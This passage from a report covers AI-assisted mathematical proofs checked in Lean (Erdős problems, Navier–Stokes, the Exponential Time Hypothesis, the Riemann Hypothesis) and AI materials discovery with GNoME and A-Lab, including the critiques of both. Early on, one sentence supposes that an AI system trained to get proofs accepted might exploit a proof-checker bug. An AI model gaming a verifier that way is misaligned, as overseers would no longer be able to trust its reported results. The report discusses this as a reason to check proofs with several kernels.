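1. Does the formal statement match the claim?
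2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. Someone could easily leave out "positive" in the Lean version. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the formal statement would be false. This slip is harmless, because Lean should not accept a proof of a false statement. A slip that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean could accept a proof that establishes less than its author claims.

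A human expert can usually check a short statement quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The meaning of the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of mostly AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully.

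The first question also matters for the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of 290 results that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that its main theorem had been checked. OpenAI has retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

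A proof's size alone can make it difficult to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to endorse the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code compiled.

The third question is partly about hidden assumptions. Anyone can "prove" a conjecture in one line by adding it as an axiom. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones. An unfinished step, which Lean users mark with "sorry", also appears on that list. A tool called comparator checks that the code proves the statement people agreed on beforehand.

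The fourth question is worth asking because Lean's kernel has had a bug of this kind, and an AI system trained to get proofs accepted might find another. The usual protection is to check the proof with several kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

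### The first Erdős problems

Harmonic's AI system Aristotle had an early success with Erdős problem 728. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle had produced a Lean proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that mathematicians on Bloom's site first called it a partial result because the problem's wording was vague, but later agreed that Aristotle had fully resolved the problem on its own. One contributor who had often found earlier solutions to problems credited to AI found none for this one.

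Google DeepMind reported that its agent Aletheia had solved four Erdős problems autonomously in December 2025. One asked about sums of the form

$$\sum_{n} \frac{1}{a_n a_{n+1}},$$

where the whole numbers $a_n$ grow extremely fast. Aletheia proved the main case of a theorem that such a sum is always irrational, which means that no fraction equals it exactly. Another AI system then translated the resulting paper's theorems into 8,513 lines of Lean with no unfinished steps, according to *LeanMarathon* (2026). People had posed all these problems and put them on a public list, but the systems found their own routes to the proofs.

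Most Erdős problems are obscure, and many have had little attention. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a somewhat famous one, the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI describes that announcement as the start of the "craziest six months in math history."

### Navier–Stokes

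The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, with density 1, they are

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}}{\partial t} + (\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{u} = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{f}, \qquad \nabla\cdot\mathbf{u} = 0.$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity and $\mathbf{f}$ any outside force. The open question was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in finite time. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

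Clay accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, flows with no outside force always stay smooth. Under C and D, a flow can break down, and a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced a proof of C and D. In the announced proof, a smooth force drives a fluid from rest into a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite.

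The problem as Clay wrote it therefore has an answer, but A and B remain open, because a breakdown with a force doesn't imply one without it. Scientific American reports that most experts leave the force out when they write the problem because they assume it makes no difference. The mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa realised that the force might make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, pursued their idea with the help of language models. By 15 August, they had proved a breakdown in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

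OpenAI chose the problem after hearing a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones, with separate groups of agents attempting each version of the Navier–Stokes statement. Nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours found a breakdown in the unforced Euler equations. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They also shared the most useful insights between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

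The agents found the argument, while people decided where to apply the effort and passed on partial results. The rumour may also have helped, because it gave OpenAI a reason to keep trying. Similarly, AlphaEvolve did much better on Nikodym sets after the researchers told it that a better answer existed.

The developer Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents produced across all problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the 130 billion for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

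The main dispute has been about credit. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Buckmaster accused the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck of pressing him to drop Alpöge as a co-author, and that Bubeck called the allegation "false and inflammatory".

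OpenAI published a 165-page proof and the Lean code, so others can repeat the Lean check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Clay's rules for awarding the prize require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. OpenAI does not intend to claim it. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on the same problem.

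### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and local smoothing

The 3-SAT problem asks whether some setting of $n$ on–off switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three switches. Trying every setting takes $2^n$ steps. Cleverer algorithms need roughly $1.3^n$, which still grows exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, says that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about

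$$2^{\delta n}$$

steps in the worst case, for some fixed $\delta$ greater than zero. An algorithm that needed only $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps, for example, would refute it. Hundreds of papers use ETH to argue that other problems have no fast solution.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found an algorithm fast enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The model had produced the proof on 16 October and checked it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker limit on the running time than the paper does, but Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that it is still enough to refute the hypothesis. The result doesn't settle whether P equals NP, because the algorithm is slower than any polynomial in $n$.

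Hours later, Anthropic said its own model had reached a nearly identical proof on the same day, also checked in Lean, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. If the two companies worked independently, the agreement is evidence that the idea was within reach of several leading models by mid-October. The Lean checks are better evidence than the agreement that the proof is correct, because two nearly identical proofs can share a mistake.

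OpenAI chose three reviewers: Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate ETH, and Ryan Williams of MIT. They wrote that people should not take their participation as certification, and asked for all the raw data, which OpenAI agreed to publish. A panel of mathematical advisers had recommended the day before that companies not appoint reviewers in advance, because doing so gives some researchers earlier access than others. At the end of October, researchers were still examining both companies' proofs and had not independently verified them, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, which relays a report by WIRED.

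OpenAI also announced a proof of Sogge's local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture concerns how much smoother a wave is when averaged over a period of time than at a single instant, when it can be sharply focused. The proof would also settle the Kakeya conjecture, about the size of sets that contain a line segment in every direction, which mathematicians first proved in three dimensions in 2025. Enter.co mentions a Lean check for the ETH result but not for this one, so outsiders have yet to confirm OpenAI's claim.

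A physics result from the same day shows why Buzzard's first question matters. OpenAI said it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which is part of another Millennium problem. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that Clay's description of the problem explicitly excludes this kind of existence proof unless it comes with further properties that OpenAI has not established. If he is right, OpenAI's description of its result could be misleading even if the Lean code has no errors.

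### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and extends to almost every complex number $s$. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis says that all its other zeros have real part ½. This is equivalent to a statement about prime numbers. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{Li}(x)$ is a standard estimate of it, then for some constant $C$ and all $x \ge 2$,

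$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{Li}(x)| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\log x .$$

For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the estimate is off by only about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate stays about as accurate for all larger numbers.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude in about six weeks. He chose the problem and the general approach. He started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a similar statement in a simpler setting, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial with a zero repeated $M$ times at each point being counted. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counting repeats, so there are at most $D/M$ points.

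Derivatives show how often a zero repeats, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so Alpöge instead used a chain of theta lifts, which are transformations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. In his letter, which thezvi quotes at length, he credits Claude with working out that the chain should have about $\sqrt{X}$ steps for a sum over the numbers up to $X$. He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

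By Alpöge's account, the proof was a joint achievement in which an expert set the direction and the AI did most of the later work. This account is his alone, and he admits in a footnote that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

#### What the checkers established

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct, and the two organisations that develop the software endorsed the certification. The proof does well on all four of Buzzard's questions.

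The formal statement is the definition of the Riemann Hypothesis already in Mathlib, so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit his proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added a formal statement to the library. Dozens of people compiled all 175,187 files and got the same result. *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked the five main theorems and found that they used only Lean's three standard axioms.

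Several kernels accepted the proof, including nanoda, which took 28 minutes. According to Mint (2026), two of the other checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The checks used an inert copy of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not affect them. A few repeat checks were still running on 22 November, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com, including one with Lean's standard kernel on the full exported proof. None of the completed checks had found an error.

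The certified theorems also include the version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that number theorists use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Still broader versions remain unproved.

#### Understanding and the prize

The proof has been certified but is not yet understood. The machine-written draft is more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge says he is presenting the argument before he has mastered the mathematics around it. He expects others to simplify it quickly. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks without finding an error, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and has posted a draft explanation of the methods.

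Before the announcement, mathematicians disagreed about how they would regard such a proof. In interviews summarised in Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, Jordan Ellenberg said that a huge Lean proof nobody could read would not count for him as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, thought it would be a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first, because researchers could break it up and study the parts.

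The disagreement matters for what AI systems could do in other fields. Because several proof-checking kernels have checked each step, people can trust a 17-million-line proof that nobody understands. They would have no such reason to trust an equally long argument about which drug to develop.

The Clay Institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. As with Navier–Stokes, the institute cannot consider awarding the prize until at least two years after a qualifying publication, even with a flawless Lean proof.

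### How many problems AI systems fail to solve

Famous successes are weak evidence of how often the systems fail. OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* criticizes it for not disclosing how many. The Navier–Stokes effort doesn't provide a better measure of failure, because OpenAI moved its agents off the other Millennium problems before they had a full chance to solve them.

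Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built a benchmark to measure what share of a set of open mathematical problems AI systems can solve. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes its 68 problems, all of which were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty from the 652 open problems on his site. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Five AI systems were tested, each with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3 per cent).

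This is a prospective test with a perfect verifier and a complete count of failures, but the sample is small. If the 68 problems are typical of their kind, two successes are compatible with a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. The budget for Navier–Stokes was also more than 20,000 times as large at public prices. The benchmark therefore measures what a model can do on a small budget without help, while the famous proofs show what companies can achieve with a great deal of computing or an expert's guidance.

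The figure may already be out of date. Epoch AI (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved since the set was fixed, though that count includes solutions by people and attempts outside the benchmark's budget. The published solutions also make later runs harder to interpret, because future models might have them in their training data. As of 29 October, none of the models Epoch had tested had training data recent enough to include them.

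The Riemann proof is harder to dismiss as cherry-picked than most examples because, as Yudkowsky points out, people had named that problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

### Is mathematics an open domain?

There is a good case that these were all well-specified subproblems. The Clay Institute published its Navier–Stokes statement in 2000, and Mathlib contained a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis before anyone had a proof. In both cases, the goal, the allowed answers and the verifier were fixed before the work began. Failed attempts cost money but did no other harm, and no opponent was trying to prevent the proof. People also chose all of these problems, often decades earlier.

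The opposing argument is that a proof can introduce any new concept at any point, so there is no list of moves to choose from. Go has about $10^{360}$ possible games, whereas Alpöge's proof would have more than $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ candidates even if each line had only two possible versions. Lean can confirm a correct proof but gives little indication of whether an unfinished approach will work, so a system has to judge for itself which ideas deserve more effort, which is a form of foresight.

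Lean makes the search easier than that number suggests, since a system can break a proof into smaller statements and check each separately. But somebody has to think of the right smaller statements. AlphaEvolve's score rises as a packing gets better, whereas Claude had no score to measure whether it was getting closer to proving the Riemann Hypothesis.

The experts' surprise supports the same side. In March 2026, Tao said that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Most computer scientists in the field accepted ETH as true, so the model's result contradicted expert opinion about the answer as well as the method. However, The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* describes Williams as a long-time sceptic of ETH, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already seen the potential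 of the outside force in Navier–Stokes. Stepanov's method was more than fifty years old. People had therefore already found parts of these approaches, even if they had not developed them into complete proofs.

A human proof may also be close. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis of more than 900 pages without AI, though he says it is far from ready. If his proof turns out to be correct, the AI-assisted proof will look more like a faster way to get a result that humans could reach on their own.

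On balance, these subproblems are well specified but need much more imagination than designing a packing. They show that a perfect verifier can be enough for AI systems to succeed even when the space of ideas is unlimited and nobody has a good measure of partial progress. Scientists working in an open domain may also never get a clear signal that they have succeeded.

### Forecasting the proof

Almost nobody expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 2026. In July, Metaculus forecasters expected one in the 2040s, and a week before the proof was announced they still expected it around 2035. Thirty-five days before the announcement, Tao said a proof needed something beyond current AI and suggested "maybe 2050". Superforecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that any of the five remaining Millennium problems would be solved by the end of the year.

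Claude did no better. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, it put the chance of a proof within 40 days at about 0.05 per cent and called anything above 0.5 per cent "badly miscalibrated". Claude later said its biggest error was not treating the question itself as a sign that someone might already have a proof.

This is one forecast, and people shared it because it was so wrong. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 2,000 events a 0.05 per cent chance, about one should happen. Claude presumably had no information about Alpöge's work when it answered, and it may not have been the version that helped with the proof. Still, it was not justified in ruling out a chance as high as 1 in 200, and its mathematical ability did not prevent the mistake.

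Proving and forecasting are different skills, and repeated attempts help only with proving. Claude had failed with 650 ideas in an earlier attempt on the hypothesis, but a later attempt still succeeded. A forecast has to be right the first time, and no proof-checking kernel can verify it in advance.

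## Predicted materials and robotic synthesis

Materials scientists have no equivalent of Lean. A computer calculation can estimate whether a proposed crystal would be stable, but they also need to know whether anyone can make it and whether it would be useful. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced 381,000 new crystals that such calculations predicted would be stable, and researchers at Berkeley reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists soon disputed how many of these were new.

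### Calculating whether a crystal is stable

A compound is stable if its atoms can't release energy by rearranging into other compounds. To check this, researchers need the energy of the compound and of everything it could turn into. They usually calculate these energies with density functional theory (DFT), which derives a crystal's energy from its electron density at each point in space. This takes far less computation than tracking every electron separately, but researchers have to approximate part of the formula, called the functional.

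Suppose chemists know of only one compound of the elements A and B, with equal numbers of each atom. Its energy is −500 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, on a scale where pure A and pure B are both at zero. A program now proposes A₃B. The same four atoms could instead form two atoms of pure A and one unit of AB, with an average energy of

$$\frac{2 \times 0 + 2 \times (-500)}{4} = -250 \text{ meV per atom}.$$

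If DFT gives an energy of −200 meV for A₃B, then A₃B is 50 meV above this mixture and can release energy by breaking up into A and AB. If DFT gives −300 meV, A₃B is 50 meV below the mixture and counts as stable.

On a graph of energy against composition, all mixtures of element A and compound AB lie on the straight line between them. The *convex hull* is the lowest chain of such lines, with a stable compound at each corner and every unstable compound above it. The same method works for three or more elements, using more dimensions.

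A new corner can make other compounds count as unstable. Suppose the program also proposes A₂B, at −340. A mixture of A and AB with the same overall ratio of A to B is at −333, so A₂B is stable relative to the previously known materials. But a mixture of A₃B and AB with that ratio is at −367, so A₂B is not stable once A₃B is included.

The calculation describes a crystal at absolute zero, whereas chemists make most of these compounds in furnaces. It also needs a definite atom in each position. In many real crystals, two similar elements share one set of positions at random, which chemists call compositional disorder. For example, sodium and potassium mix freely in a crystal made from their two chlorides. Finally, the hull doesn't show how to make a compound. A stable compound may never form if its ingredients first turn into something else that doesn't react further.

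### GNoME's search

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, the system behind Google DeepMind's announcement. Its neural networks predict the energy that DFT would calculate, so researchers need to run the slower DFT calculation only on promising candidates. The first networks learned from about 69,000 crystals in the Materials Project, a public database of computed materials.

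In each round, a program generated candidates by swapping elements in known crystals, and the networks picked out those likely to be stable. DFT then calculated their energies, which became training data for the next round. GNoME screened more than a billion candidates this way. In a parallel search, the networks received only a chemical formula, and the researchers tried 100 random structures for each formula that looked promising.

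According to DFT, fewer than 6 per cent of the structures GNoME selected at the start were stable, but after six rounds more than 80 per cent were. The rate for the formula-only search rose from under 3 per cent to 33 per cent. Merchant and colleagues put the rate in earlier work at 1 per cent. The final networks' energy predictions were off by an average of 11 meV per atom. The networks also made accurate predictions for crystals with five or more elements, although they had trained on crystals with no more than four.

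These hit rates are evidence that the networks could predict stability, because they made their predictions before the DFT calculations. Earlier searches had relied on chemists' intuition about which elements can replace each other, so GNoME was probably superhuman at finding crystals that DFT rates as stable. However, this comparison relies on published figures, and no team of chemists competed with GNoME on the same candidates.

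GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. When the new structures were also compared with one another, 381,000 remained stable. This raised the number of known stable crystals from 48,000 to 421,000.

Experimenters working independently had made 736 of GNoME's crystals. GNoME's starting data came from March 2021, so some of these matches resemble successful prospective tests. The 736 are about 0.2 per cent of the 381,000, but this can't be read as a success rate because nobody had tried to make most of the others, and databases of measured crystals don't record failed attempts. Merchant and colleagues also checked 3,182 compositions added to the Materials Project since the snapshot. GNoME had found 2,202 of them, and its structure matched for 91 per cent of those. The Materials Project includes computed materials as well as measured ones,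 so some of these matches may be between two calculations.

### How the robotic laboratory worked

The Berkeley laboratory, A-Lab, tried to make compounds that were on or very near the hull but that the Materials Project listed as only theoretical. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe how the lab chose recipes, mixed and heated powders, and identified the products with little human help.

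A model trained on 33,343 published recipes proposed ingredients by looking for known materials similar to the target. For a magnesium nickel phosphate, it found a barium magnesium phosphate and replaced the barium carbonate in that material's recipe with nickel oxide. A second model chose the temperature. Robots then weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured its X-ray diffraction pattern.

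Layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles. If the distance between layers is $d$ and the X-rays have wavelength $\lambda$, the reflections that matter most here satisfy

$$\lambda = 2d\sin\theta .$$

The pattern is a series of peaks, each at an angle that corresponds to one of the crystal's spacings. A neural network compared A-Lab's patterns with simulated ones to identify the compounds in each sample. A second program then performed Rietveld refinement, adjusting a model of those compounds until the pattern calculated from it fitted the measured one. This program was trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded closer fits, using eight patterns from samples of a single compound.

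If the target made up less than half of the product, A-Lab used the failed attempt's results to choose another recipe. Its first recipes for a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉, gave glassy samples at 1,100 °C. At 800 °C, they produced two simpler phosphates, which could release only 8 meV per atom by combining into the target, too little to drive the reaction well. A-Lab therefore tried untested combinations of ingredients, and one of them formed a different intermediate compound, which could release 77 meV per atom in forming the target. Heating that mixture to 1,000 °C produced a sample that was 75 per cent CaFe₂P₂O₉.

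The original paper reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 targets, or 71 per cent. No human chemists attempted the same list, so it is hard to tell how good that rate is. Computed stability didn't clearly predict which targets A-Lab could make, but this is only weak evidence against it as a predictor, because nearly all the targets were on or near the convex hull.

In 11 of the 17 failures, the reactions were too slow. Szymanski and colleagues traced three others to probable errors in the DFT calculations. For instance, every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃, a well-known compound that DFT wrongly rates as highly unstable.

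### Are GNoME's crystals new?

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) assessed GNoME's predictions from the perspective of experimental chemists and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once credible, novel and useful.

Their main objection concerns disorder. One of GNoME's crystals, TbSmSeO₂, has terbium and samarium in separate positions. These two metals have the same charge and nearly the same size, so they would almost certainly mix at random, forming a slight variation on a structure that chemists already know from lanthanum.

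Temperature favours the mixed version. When two elements share a set of positions equally and at random, the number of possible arrangements lowers the free energy, which determines stability at a given temperature, by

$$k_B T \ln 2$$

per shared position, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C, this is about 76 meV. Two of the five atoms in TbSmSeO₂ are in shared positions, so mixing lowers the free energy by about 30 meV per atom. Keeping the metals apart would have to save more energy than that, and DFT at absolute zero leaves this effect out entirely.

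Cheetham and Seshadri drew ten crystals at random from GNoME's published list of 384,870 and traced all ten to known structures. For example, the hafnium, zirconium and niobium in Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁ are likely to mix, which makes it a variant of Zr₄Ir₂N, a compound from the 1960s. A sample of ten is too small to rule out that up to a quarter of the list has new structures. Merchant and colleagues counted more than 45,500 new structure types, about one for every eight crystals, although artificial ordering may have created some of them.

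Comparing the whole list with measured crystals gives stronger evidence. Chemists sort crystals by symmetry into classes called space groups. The four most common groups in GNoME's list, which cover about a third of its crystals, all lack a centre of symmetry. Only one of the 24 most common groups among measured crystals lacks one, and it covers about 1 per cent of them. Putting similar atoms in separate positions lowers a crystal's symmetry, so widespread artificial ordering would explain the difference.

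It would also explain why the list is so long. The 14 rare-earth metals and yttrium are chemically very similar, and there are 455 ways to choose three of these 15 elements. A single known structure could therefore produce hundreds of entries even before the program varied the proportions.

*Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compares 5,000 of GNoME's crystals with 81,531 formulas of crystals measured since 1980. Only 3.6 per cent of the 5,000 use a set of elements found in any of those formulas, but 76.8 per cent have familiar proportions. A combination that is new by this measure could be a real discovery or an old compound with one rare earth swapped for another. The 5,000 were a curated selection, so they may not be typical of GNoME's output.

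Some entries are doubtful for other reasons. TbSmF₃₀ contains far more fluorine than its metals could bind, and the predicted structure has loose fluorine molecules inside it. More than 41,000 entries, about 11 per cent, contain highly radioactive elements such as plutonium or actinium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of the longest-lived form of actinium, so actinium is too scarce for its compounds to be widely used as materials.

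Merchant and colleagues identified 528 crystals as promising lithium-ion conductors that could replace the liquid in batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri reply that the proposed compounds contain elements that let lithium move easily, but that such compounds tend to break down at battery voltages. They argue that a compound should be called a material only once it has shown a useful function, and that none of GNoME's compounds had done so.

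They still consider the overall approach sound and expect the list to contain some strikingly novel compounds. They also note that most breakthroughs in materials, including lithium-ion batteries, came from exploring compounds that chemists already had. A tenfold increase in real compounds would therefore be valuable even if nobody knew in advance which ones were useful.

### The missing peak

The dispute over A-Lab was about what its robots had made. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 compounds that A-Lab's developers claimed to have made, including two that had needed human help, and concluded that none was new.

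One of the compounds was an oxide of zinc, nickel and antimony, Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂. In the Materials Project's prediction, nickel and antimony atoms occupy separate positions. A version in which they share positions at random has been known since 2003. X-ray diffraction can easily distinguish the two versions because X-rays scatter from electrons, and antimony has 51 while nickel has 28. The predicted version should produce a very strong diffraction peak at 17.9 degrees, and the known version a much weaker one.

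A-Lab's measured pattern doesn't have the strong peak. The structure file its developers published with the result also has nickel and antimony mixed, contrary to the prediction. So the evidence is clearly against the predicted crystal. Leeman and colleagues could account for the pattern with a known zinc–nickel–antimony oxide and two impurities.

Other cases are less clear. Iron and chromium have almost the same number of electrons, so the ordered and disordered forms of Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ produce nearly identical X-ray diffraction patterns. Chemists had described the disordered form in 1970, and Leeman and colleagues argue that it is the better explanation without evidence of ordering. This is a reasonable rule for claiming a discovery, but it doesn't prove that the predicted crystal was absent.

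Leeman and colleagues found that 24 of the 36 compounds the developers had classed as full successes showed no evidence of the predicted ordering and had a known disordered version. They judged the fits to the X-ray data to be very poor for 18 compounds. For eight, the structure used in the fit differed from the predicted one, and three had already been reported with the predicted structure. Some compounds had several of these problems. Leeman and colleagues had to read the X-ray data off published graphs, and they don't claim that their own fits are definitive.

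They also criticise how the laboratory checks its results. A good numerical fit isn't enough, because one missing peak can rule out a structure while barely affecting the overall score. An expert would also check whether known compounds explain the pattern equally well. Rewarding a program for a closer fit does not reward it for making that check. Five of A-Lab's compounds turned out to be relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment used in ancient Egypt.

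Leeman and colleagues found significant problems with all of the 43 compounds except CaFe₂P₂O₉, which A-Lab had made only after working out a better recipe. They count it as known because mineralogists had reported it as a new natural mineral by the time the A-Lab paper appeared. But according to the paper's supplement, that report came out after the paper was submitted. If so, CaFe₂P₂O₉ is a good example of foresight, because a database predicted the compound and a robot made it before other researchers independently reported finding it in nature.

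### What the correction changed

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, who developed A-Lab, later wrote in *Author Correction* that they had meant the compounds were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science", meaning that the recipe-planning models had not seen them in training. The original summary had called them "novel compounds", which most readers would have taken to mean that nobody had made them before.

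The correction also revises the count. One of the 41 successes, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, had been in the training data by mistake, so it no longer counts as a target or a success. That leaves 40 successes out of 57 targets. The developers then reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and found that four of the 40 were inconclusive. The corrected result is 36 out of 57, or 63 per cent, and peer reviewers assessed the new analysis. (It is a coincidence that Leeman and colleagues' list of full successes also had 36 compounds. That list included the two made with human help and left out seven in which the target was less than half of the sample.)

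Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as success. The corrected paper accepts a partly disordered version of a target with the same overall composition and basic structure. Szymanski and colleagues point out that the Materials Project lists every compound as ordered because standard calculations can't represent partially occupied atomic sites, so a disordered product could be the real form of the predicted compound. Leeman and colleagues reject this because ordering can change a compound's magnetic and electrical properties.

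In the supplement to the corrected paper, Szymanski and colleagues list any earlier report of each target or a closely related compound, which makes it possible to test A-Lab on less familiar chemistry. They found no earlier report for 13 of the 57 targets. A-Lab failed to make nine of those 13 but only eight of the other 44. Leeman and colleagues dispute the evidence for the other four of the 13, and the correction may count some of those four as inconclusive.

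A-Lab was therefore much better at making compounds similar to ones that chemists had already made. This fits its method of choosing recipes, which worked best when it could copy the recipe for a closely related compound. Compounds without earlier reports may also simply be harder to make.

### Disorder in later predictions

Later studies have tried to estimate how much of GNoME's list would be disordered. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) used a machine-learning model to select GNoME crystals that chemists could probably make. Of the selected crystals with four elements, 81 per cent contain three or more metals, compared with 23 per cent of the four-element crystals that chemists have made. Among these metal-rich predictions, 86 per cent include at least two metals whose atoms differ in size by less than 15 per cent, so they could swap places. Similar size doesn't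 guarantee mixing, so this shows only how many crystals are at risk of disorder.

A more conservative method gives a far lower figure. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) looked for known disordered crystals that match GNoME's ordered ones, and found matches for only 0.73 per cent of a sample of 50,000. This is a lower bound, because a disordered version that nobody has measured can't produce a match. The same paper cites predictive studies that suggest most of GNoME's structures are prone to disorder. Laboratory tests would be needed to narrow the range between these estimates.

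MatterGen, a Microsoft model from 2025, generates new crystal structures directly instead of filtering variations on known ones. Its developers tested it by having a laboratory make one of its proposals, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr₂O₆. According to *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026), the MatterGen workflow included a step for matching ordered structures with disordered ones. A later reanalysis nevertheless argued that the compound belonged to a known family of disordered oxides. Chemists had made a disordered form of it in 1971. The compound is real, but whether MatterGen discovered or rediscovered it is disputed.

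### A check with the same blind spot

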